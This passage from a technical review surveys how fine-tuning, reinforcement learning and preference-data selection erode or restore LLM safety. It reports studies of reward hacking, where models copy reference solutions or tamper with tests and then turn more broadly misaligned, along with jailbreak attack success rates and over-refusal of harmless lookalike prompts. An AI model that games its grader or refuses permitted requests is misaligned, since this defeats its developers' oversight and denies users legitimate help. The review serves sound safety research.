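where |D| is the dataset's size and the second factor is the change in KL divergence from that dataset's distribution. Pretraining data vastly outnumber alignment data, so the theory predicts that further training will tend to pull a model back toward its pretrained behavior. It also predicts that more thoroughly aligned models will revert faster. Ji and colleagues found supporting evidence when they trained models on data that opposed their alignment.

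Guo and colleagues' results do not fit the second prediction well. After full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the Llama version trained on 10,000 safety examples had an ASR of 59.6%, compared with 85.7% for the version trained on 256. For Qwen, the corresponding rates were 67.5% and 72.4%. More safety training left these models somewhat safer, though the test used benign data instead of data that opposed the models' alignment.

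Bach and colleagues provide the more direct evidence for reversion. They measured KL divergences and found that models were closer to their pretrained versions after high-gradient training than after moderate-gradient training. This could mean that hard examples push models in a different direction from other examples, or only that they push them further in the same direction.

A rough calculation can compare the two possibilities. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If A is the fine-tuned model's divergence from the aligned model, P its divergence from the pretrained model, and D the divergence between those two, the law of cosines gives

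cosine = (D + A − P) / (2√(D A))

A cosine of 1 means fine-tuning moved the model straight toward its pretrained behavior, and a cosine of 0 means it moved perpendicular to that direction. The researchers do not report D, so the table uses three assumed values for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training examples | P | A | Cosine if D = 0.62 | Cosine if D = 0.80 | Cosine if D = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-gradient | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
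| Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Moderate-gradient | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

If D is 0.62, only the high-gradient and random examples moved the model toward its pretrained behavior. If D is 1.10, all three sets moved it in almost the same direction, and the high-gradient set just moved it further. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B are ambiguous in the same way, and there the directions match when D is about 0.6. We can tell from the published numbers that high-gradient training ended nearer to pretrained behavior, but not whether hard examples specifically move a model in that direction or only move it further. Reporting D and comparing models at equal distances from the aligned model would help settle this.

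The researchers also don't report which prompts they used for these measurements. People wrote the answers in Dolly, so a model that learns their style may come to resemble a pretrained model on ordinary questions while still refusing every request it refused before. Measuring the divergences separately on harmful requests would show whether safety itself had reverted.

Two other findings suggest that drift is more than a reversal of alignment. In the runs Wang and colleagues tracked, the models moved steadily along the danger direction but hardly backward along the safety direction. *AsFT* (2025) reports that changes along the line between unaligned and aligned parameters preserved safety, while changes perpendicular to it were strongly associated with harm. Only some perpendicular directions can be dangerous, because nearly every random direction is also perpendicular to that line, and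 Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate short moves in random directions.

### How much the choice of examples can do

Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a gentler training method than full fine-tuning, and found that the choice of examples determined whether the model stayed safe. When they ranked examples with the BeaverTails danger direction, training on the highest-risk sets produced ASRs between 30.0% and 79.8%, compared with 0.2% to 4.7% for the lowest-risk sets. Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning, and none of the selections they tried brought the ASR below 52.7%. The two studies used different benchmarks and rankings, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the training method limits how much selection can lower the ASR.

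Springer and colleagues also found that the effect of how examples are selected depends on the training method. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, and rated the harmfulness of the models' responses from 1 (harmless) to 5. With full fine-tuning, the average rating was 1.76 for random examples and 3.70 for the selected ones. With LoRA, the ratings were 1.31 and 1.18, so the selected examples did no extra harm.

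The first-order account partly explains why safety can erode without hard examples. The choice of examples affects how much harm each step does, while the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the model's parameters move. At the same learning rate, 12 steps that each have an inner product of −0.05 with the safety gradient do as much damage as one step with −0.60. If every available example does some harm, selection can slow the damage but cannot stop it.

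A developer should start with training settings that teach the task without damaging general ability, then test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If it refuses fewer of them than before, removing risky examples is worth trying, unless the model needs to learn something from them. Training on a few refusals after fine-tuning may repair the damage more easily, but the developer should also check that the model still answers harmless questions.

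## Hard problems in reinforcement learning

Unlike the fine-tuning methods described so far, which use supplied answers, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. A hard problem is one the model rarely solves. A program grades the attempts to determine which are rewarded, for example by checking a final answer or running tests on code. Reinforcement learning usually erodes earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. But when correct solutions are rare, a larger share of the rewarded attempts may exploit a weakness in the grading program.

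### How group-relative training treats a hard problem

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, say eight, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 or 0. The program then computes an advantage for each attempt:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If a fraction q of the attempts in a group succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each failure has an advantage of −√(q/(1 − q)). If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update.

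Let p be the pass rate, the chance that one attempt succeeds. The eight attempts in a group all succeed or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate | Groups of eight with no update | Average total advantage of the successes in a group of eight | Advantage of one success in a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.21 | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.94 | 4.4 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 2.70 | 2.0 |
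| 0.50 | 0.8% | 3.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.94 | 0.2 |

The advantage of 4.4 at a pass rate of 0.05 applies only to large groups. In a group of eight, a single success is an eighth of the attempts, so its advantage is √7, or about 2.6. That is still much more than the 1.0 each success gets when half the group succeeds.

Problems of medium difficulty produce the largest total update, but a lone success on a hard problem gets the largest individual update. *DRIFT* (2026) recommends full-strength updates for pass rates between about 0.2 and 0.8, much as InfoSFT favors tokens of moderate confidence in supervised training. Pass rate and gradient norm measure different things, since a problem the model never solves has no reward gradient.

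### Do hard problems teach more?

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* sampled five answers to each math problem in GSM8K, ranked the problems by pass rate, and trained models with GRPO on a tenth of them. Hard problems had a 30-point advantage over easy ones, but a much smaller advantage over random ones. The table gives the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Medium | Random | Hardest tenth |
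|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems beat training on a random tenth by 1 to 5 points. The margin was 4 to 15 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects, but each training set for that task contained only about a dozen problems. Only the hard set improved Qwen3-4B's score on 15 competition problems, and the model solved just one more problem.

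The hard problems helped because the models could sometimes solve them. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34% of training steps on the hard set had mixed results, compared with 4% on the easy set.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines hard problems more strictly, as those the model failed in all eight attempts, and reaches a different conclusion. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset. The two results are compatible if the most useful problems are the hardest ones that the model still solves occasionally. Eight attempts are only a rough test of whether the model can solve a problem, since a model that solves it 20% of the time will still fail all eight attempts 17% of the time.

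The same researchers trained models on one problem at a time, with ten from each difficulty level. Training on some hard problems improved accuracy on other questions, but training on many others lowered it sharply, sometimes below the starting level. In some of the harmful cases, the rewarded attempt reached the correct answer without valid reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) also found that the reasoning behind correct answers was worse on problems with low initial pass rates. A lucky guess gets the same advantage as a sound solution, and that advantage is large on a hard problem.

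Training on hard problems can also make a model forget easy ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, showed this first in a small image classifier that had seen some digits far more often than others. Training it with GRPO on the rare digits initially increased the share of images it could get right within several tries, but with longer training that share fell because the classifier was forgetting the common digits. They report the same trade-off in language models, where training on hard problems expanded what the model could solve the most, but prolonged training on them hurt performance on easy ones.

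### Why training on a model's own attempts forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, to compare models that scored equally on the new task. In these comparisons, the GRPO models kept more of their ability on six unrelated benchmarks, even though their training included no KL penalty.

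The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models. Changes in the parameters were much poorer predictors.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the benefit came from training on the model's own attempts or from penalizing failures. Training only on the model's own successes caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while penalizing failures but using answers from another source caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether failures were penalized.

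Their theory also suggests why hard problems should cause more forgetting. Among all the ways to succeed every time, the one closest to the original model is to keep its successful attempts in their original proportions and drop the rest. Each successful attempt becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

ln(1/p) = −ln p

This minimum is 0.7 for a pass rate of 0.5, 3.0 for 0.05 and 6.9 for 0.001, so even the smallest change that solves a hard problem is large. In one example from the one-problem experiments above, the model reached a high reward on a hard problem only after its KL divergence had grown much more than it did on easier ones. The calculation applies only to the problem being trained, not to how far the change spreads to other prompts.

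*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main result on more models. Its supervised fine-tuning used answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised, gain | Supervised, drop | GRPO, gain | GRPO, drop |
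|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data and trained on the correct ones.

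Chen and colleagues question whether KL divergence explains forgetting as well as *RL's Razor* suggests. In their smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, though this figure pools tasks with very different scales, which probably weakens it. GRPO on arithmetic gave Llama-3.2-1B a divergence of 70.6 with no forgetting, while supervised training on general knowledge gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points. Even within a single task, runs with higher divergence did not always forget more. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign when comparing runs on the same task, but a poor measure for comparing forgetting across tasks.

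The protection had a limit in their simulations. When the new behavior was far from anything the simulated model already did, the model began to forget under reinforcement learning too. Problems with a very low pass rate may be such a case, although their language-model experiments did not vary problem difficulty.

### Refusals after reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks but reported their results only as part of the average drop. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful responses directly, using 1,418 requests from five benchmarks. It reports that the share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 points after reinforcement learning on math or code and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

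The average decrease in harmful responses is misleading for anyone starting with an aligned model. It comes entirely from two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that responded harmfully to 60% of the requests before training. In the other four runs, the share of harmful responses rose by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points. The next table covers the models that already followed instructions, with the five benchmarks weighted by size.

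| Starting model | Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, math | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 44.1% |

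Reinforcement learning harmed safety far less than supervised training did, but it still caused some harm. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the training method, because other groups had trained the two supervised models on different data.

Cho and colleagues prove that safety stays the same if success and safety are unrelated among a model's possible responses to a prompt. But their proof treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover drift on prompts outside the training task.

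None of these experiments compared refusals after training on hard problems with refusals after training on easy ones. The evidence supports the view that reinforcement learning erodes earlier behaviors less overall, but it doesn't show that favoring hard problems is safe.

### When the rewarded attempt is an exploit

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, for instance by interfering with the tests or copying a solution that the developer left accessible. Suppose a model exploits the grader in 2% of its attempts, regardless of how hard the problem is.

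| Honest pass rate | Share of rewarded attempts that are exploits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 67% |

Staying close to the original model does not protect against cheating here. Among models that always earn the reward, the one closest to the original keeps the original ratio of honest solutions to exploits, so it would cheat two-thirds of the time on the hardest problems in the table.

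GRPO's normalization adds to the effect. If a group of eight attempts contains one exploit and no honest successes, the exploit has an advantage of 2.6. If the group also contains four honest successes, the exploit's advantage falls to 0.8, and those successes get four-fifths of the total reinforcement.

*Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast code for graphics chips. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference solution, probably because it could not earn a reward any other way. Switching to a more capable model helped, though that model also found shortcuts. In an early run for *Maco-RL* (2026), exploits made up 12% of all attempts on one set of coding tasks but 43% of those that earned a reward.

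The best direct test of difficulty is in Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems whose grader had a loophole, using sets of equal size on which the model's initial pass rate was 20%, 38% or 49%. Exploits came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten runs on the hardest set and in six of ten on the easiest, where this happened about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference, so easier problems seem to do more than delay the hacking.

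Ten runs per set leave some doubt about the size of the effect. The definition also favors the easy set, because correct solutions are more common there and exploits must be more frequent to outnumber them. Still, Wong and colleagues saw the same trend when they penalized suspected exploits during training.

Training on easy problems before hard ones is not necessarily safer. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on similar coding tasks and found that hacking began earlier with an easy-first order than with many alternatives. The paper suggests that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploits.

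More attempts per problem also made hacking start earlier. If 1% of attempts are exploits, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Larger groups are also more likely to contain an honest success, which helps the model learn from hard problems, but a developer should check the grader before enlarging them.

A problem's difficulty can affect a model's tendency to cheat, as well as how much honest solutions compete with cheating for reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without further training, on three puzzles at five difficulty levels. Most cheated more as the puzzles got harder. However, some exploits are themselves hard to carry out. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on other coding tasks, but less often on the harder of two benchmarks.

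### Spread to other behavior

Reward hacking is more relevant to the erosion of safety behaviors if it also changes how a model behaves outside the training task. Wong and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned to hack rewards became more broadly misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied this effect with 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. These are an extreme kind of hard problem, because correct solutions fail and only an exploit can pass the tests. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior did not prevent the broader misalignment.

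Earlier training in good character may not stop the hacking either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models with such training still learned to hack when reinforcement learning rewarded it.

These results make it plausible that emphasizing hard problems could erode safety because some of those problems are exploitable. The harm would come from the behavior that training rewards, so limiting gradient size alone would not prevent it. A practical safeguard is to read the rewarded attempts on problems with low pass rates. These attempts are few, and individually they have the most influence on training.

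The problems are worth keeping if those attempts are honest. When the model almost never succeeds, the developer can make the problem easier instead of waiting for a lucky attempt. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does this by giving the model the first part of a reference solution and adjusting how much it reveals until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. This produces more honest successes and more groups with both successes and failures, though a weak grader would still need fixing.

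## Hard examples in the safety data itself

Safety training teaches a model directly what to refuse, whereas fine-tuning for a new task can change refusals only as a side effect. Emphasizing hard examples in the safety data should therefore make the model safer. Experiments mostly support this, but the model may also start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Training on the requests a model fails

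In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used a model's own failures to choose its safety data. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each one 64 times. Three safety classifiers judged every answer by majority vote. A prompt's difficulty is the share of its answers judged harmful, or one minus the pass rate.

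Gupta and colleagues dropped the 2,607 prompts that the model never answered harmfully, because there were no failures to correct, and the 5 that it always answered harmfully, because there was no safe answer to learn from. For each of the remaining 2,388 prompts, they picked one of the model's own safe answers at random as the training target. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on the harder half, and repeated the procedure with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

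Most prompts in the harder half were only moderately hard. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the cutoff for this half was a harmful-answer rate of about 9%, and the model already answered nearly two-thirds of these prompts safely in more than 60% of its attempts.

For comparison, the researchers trained on a random half of the same pool, and on an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts with the model's own answers. They also tried mixing in lookalikes, which are harmless prompts that use the role-play or hypothetical framing of a jailbreak. They paired each lookalike with an answer in which the model had not refused, and alternated between harmful prompts and lookalikes during training.

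The ASRs in the table are for WildJailbreak, and the other columns give the share of harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Training data | 8B, ASR | 8B, lookalikes refused | 8B, plain prompts refused | 3B, ASR | 3B, lookalikes refused | 3B, plain prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
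| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on the hardest half of the harmful prompts nearly eliminated successful attacks, but the models then refused most harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and a third to a half of plain harmless prompts. Results were similar on a second set of lookalike prompts. Training on a random half caused almost as much excessive refusal, so the problem came mostly from training only on safe answers to harmful prompts rather than from choosing the hardest ones.

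Mixing in lookalikes undid part of the damage but raised the ASR by 2 to 6 points. Gupta and colleagues call the mixed results strictly better trade-offs than the unmixed ones. That is too strong, since the mixed models are less safe, but most developers would probably prefer them. They also say that the mixed models stayed well below the original ASR on all three safety benchmarks. But on WildGuardMix, the original 8-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 3.2%, compared with 2.9% for the hardest half and 4.4% for the random half, both with lookalikes.

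The run on ordinary harmless prompts raised the larger model's ASR on ClearHarm, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, from 1.1% to 6.8%. Its refusals weakened even though the model had written the training answers itself, which probably made them easy for it to predict. Each result comes from one training run on one family of models, so small differences may not replicate.

### Why the refusals overshoot

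The first-order account of gradient size and direction can also explain the overshoot. The gradients for refusing different harmful requests should point in roughly the same direction, so a larger update on one request makes the model safer on others. But the same update also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that it processes similarly.

A toy model shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives each request a score, which is the sum of up to three weights, and refuses when the score is high. The first weight applies to every request, the second to requests framed like jailbreaks, and the third to requests with harmful intent. Refusing a harmful jailbreak during training raises all three weights by one. Answering a harmless request framed like one lowers the first two by one. The table shows how the refusal scores change.

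| Training step | Harmful jailbreak | Harmless lookalike | Plain harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful jailbreak | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Answer a harmless lookalike | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Training only on refusals makes a model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. If the training data also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the likelihood of refusal rises only for harmful requests, and by less than with refusals alone. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern, except that adding the harmless lookalikes removed only part of the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

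Harder prompts make the first step larger, because the gradient is larger when a refusal is less likely. It is about 16 times as large for a prompt the model refuses 20% of the time as for one it refuses 95% of the time. If harder prompts make the first step 1.5 times as large, the two steps together raise the scores by 2.5 for the harmful jailbreak, 1 for the lookalike and 0.5 for the plain request. This would explain why, with lookalikes mixed in, the hardest half produced both a lower ASR and more refusals of lookalikes than the random half. The prediction for plain requests held for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

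Gupta and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the random half's easier prompts teach finer distinctions. To test the two explanations, researchers could vary the proportion of lookalikes in each mixture and compare the ASRs at the same rate of excessive refusal. If the hardest half still had a lower ASR, difficulty would be doing more than strengthening the push toward refusal. In the published results for the larger model, training on the hardest half lowered the ASR by 2.8 points but raised refusals of lookalikes by 19 points, a poor tradeoff for a chatbot whose users often write fiction.

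Direct measurements support the idea that refusals spread between similar prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model during safety training and measured similarity by how training on one prompt affects the model's response to another. Toxic prompts and prompts that only sound toxic remained highly similar. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes excessive refusal to the model learning to treat harmless wording in harmful training prompts as a reason to refuse.

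The structure of the safe answers also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the structure of the safe answers. When each answer opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the XSTest benchmark. With the refusal sentence at the end, it answered 60%, and with the reason alone, 71%. It complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench under all three formats. On a second benchmark of harmful requests, the model was slightly less safe without the refusal, complying with 6% of requests when trained on the reason alone and 2% when trained on the stock opening.

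Safety fine-tuning can also make models that process images refuse more harmless requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), it raised the rate of such refusals from 15.3% to 24.7% on one benchmark. For another model, the paper cites two earlier methods that raised the rate from 21%, one to 64% and the other to 95%.

### Which refusals to add to ordinary fine-tuning

Mixing a few safety examples into the task data can limit drift, and training on a few afterward can restore refusals. This raises the question of which examples work best.

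Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, selected safety examples by behavior instead of difficulty. They sorted a pool of 2,483 examples by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They then tested each type separately by adding 50 examples of it to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Refusals of harmful instructions improved safety the most. One version of their behavior-aware sampling uses only these refusals and draws equally from each category of harm.

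The table compares this version with random selection from the whole pool. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the ASR is for SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that includes jailbreaks.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, behavior-aware | ASR, random | ASR, behavior-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
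| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without safety data, the harm score was 2.37 and the attack success rate was about 58%. Selection helped most at 100 to 150 examples, but increasing a random sample from 150 to 250 helped more than choosing the 150 carefully. Larger samples also led to more refusals of harmless prompts, so selection mainly helps by letting a developer add fewer refusals for the same level of safety.

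The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% additional data, but the matching drop in the results, from 2.37 to 1.39, required 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. The main model appears to be the base version of Llama 2, so these results may be better evidence about teaching refusals than about preserving them. On the aligned Llama 3 model, 100 behavior-aware examples gave a harm score of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for random ones, so selection still helped.

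*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested difficulty more directly. It divided harmful prompts from the Aegis dataset into easy ones, which the model already refused, and hard ones, which it answered unsafely. Fine-tuning with the hard prompts produced a lower ASR than fine-tuning with the easy ones in all three models. Every prompt had the same one-sentence refusal as its target, so the length and style of the answers cannot explain the difference, as they might in the experiments on benign data.

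The DataRx method replaces this two-way split with a continuous score. It first averages the model's internal states for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers, which gives two reference points at each layer. The refusal score R of any prompt and answer is its cosine similarity to the refusal point minus its similarity to the harmful-answer point, averaged over layers. The value of adding a safety example is then

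R(prompt, safe answer) − R(prompt, model's own answer)

For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's chatty reply −0.10, a difference of 0.24. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the model's own refusal was already about as clear as the dataset's, and the difference was −0.02. DataRx would choose the first example.

Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, which comes to about 70 safety examples for a typical set of math problems. The table gives ASRs averaged over seven tasks and three safety benchmarks. "Balanced" is Pham and colleagues' behavior-aware sampling.

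| Model | No safety data | Aegis, random | Aegis, balanced | Aegis, DataRx | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, balanced | BeaverTails, DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 59.2% | 27.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 50.1% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.7% | 37.8% | 32.9% | 30.0% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% |

The abstract highlights the fall from 59.2% to 13.7% for Llama. But random BeaverTails data made the model much less safe than no safety data, probably because that dataset includes compliant answers to harmful requests. Much of the improvement could come from leaving those out. Like DataRx, the balanced method uses only refusals, so it is a fairer comparison. DataRx's lead over it is large on BeaverTails but only 1 to 3 points on Aegis. A later table also lists higher ASRs for Llama with DataRx, 17.2% on BeaverTails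 and 5.5% on Aegis. For all three models, the choice of dataset mattered more than which of these two methods was used.

A smaller comparison gives better evidence that the model's current behavior matters. With 100 safety examples from Aegis, ranking by the refusal score of the safe answer alone gave Llama an attack success rate of 3.4%. Subtracting the score of the model's own answer lowered the rate to 0.7%. Subtracting that score did better in all six combinations of model and dataset.

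DataRx also has drawbacks. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data, lower ASRs generally came with more refusals of harmless prompts. They report little effect on task accuracy, but for Llama and Qwen, the DataRx accuracies are identical on six of seven tasks whether the safety data came from Aegis or BeaverTails. This looks like a copying error, so the accuracy claim needs checking.

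### When preference examples are too hard

Developers also align models with preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and

m = β [ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to an answer, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and β is a constant. The loss is high when training has not raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

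Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that very hard pairs did more harm than good. They measured difficulty by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half and computing its loss on the other. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged each pair's three losses, so a pair is hard if models still get it wrong after training on similar data. RHO-LOSS uses its helper model's loss in much the same way.

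Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of the pairs. The table compares it with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 general instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Selective DPO | Adjusted, DPO | Adjusted, Selective DPO |
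|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The paper's "9–16%" improvement is in percentage points of unadjusted win rate. The adjusted gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, which are still substantial.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity, because the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main problem. But swapping creates a new error wherever the original label was right. By their own account, two of the three hardest pairs they print have wrong labels, so label errors may explain part of the harm.

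Filtering also removed useful examples. Mistral scored 14.5% on grade-school math after Selective DPO, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half raised the score to 28.6%. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the researchers also attribute it to the loss of hard math examples.

Gao and colleagues' results concern alignment in the sense of matching people's preferences, so they don't show that filtering makes a model safer. A win rate on general instructions measures which answers a judge prefers, and a model could improve on it while refusing fewer harmful requests. Measures designed for safety can also give conflicting results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced fewer harmful responses as training continued but complied with more harmful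 requests. To support a claim about safety, Gao and colleagues would need to measure both harmful answers and excessive refusals.

The finding is also disputed as a rule for preference data. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained on the tenth of the pairs with the smallest m, and so the highest DPO loss. This gave higher win rates than a random tenth on all four datasets. On UltraFeedback, which Gao and colleagues also used, the adjusted win rates were 18.4% for the hardest tenth, 17.5% for a random tenth and 16.7% for a tenth chosen by Selective DPO. The amount of data may explain some of the conflict, since Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones. Qi, Xu and Jin also calculated m differently, using a separate model that had already gone through preference training.

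They also trained reward models, which score answers. Training on the hardest tenth of the examples improved accuracy on safety comparisons by 2.5 to 6.6 points over training on a random tenth. This is closer to a safety result, but it shows only that the reward models more often scored the better answer higher, and a chatbot might still give the worse one.

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues call the earlier findings contradictory in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* They scored answers with a reward model that they assumed to be correct, and treated a pair as easy when its two scores were far apart. Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller models. This supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion, although a pair whose answers are close in quality is not necessarily one that a model fails to learn.

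Hard examples may have helped in the safety experiments because the target answers were easy to learn. Refusing a request takes little skill, and Gupta and colleagues use only answers the model has already produced as targets. For the few prompts that the model always answered harmfully, they suggest having a safer model write an answer and the original model rephrase it, so that the target stays close to what the model would normally write.

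## Choosing data for the task under a limit on drift

A developer can limit drift by adding refusals to the training data or by choosing task examples that disturb other behavior less. In SAFE-DRIFT, released in November 2026, Jung and colleagues treat the choice of examples as a problem of improving the task as much as possible while keeping the change in some reference behavior under a limit. The solution depends on the direction of each example's gradient as well as its size, so a hard example can be a good or bad choice.

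### The best step under a drift budget

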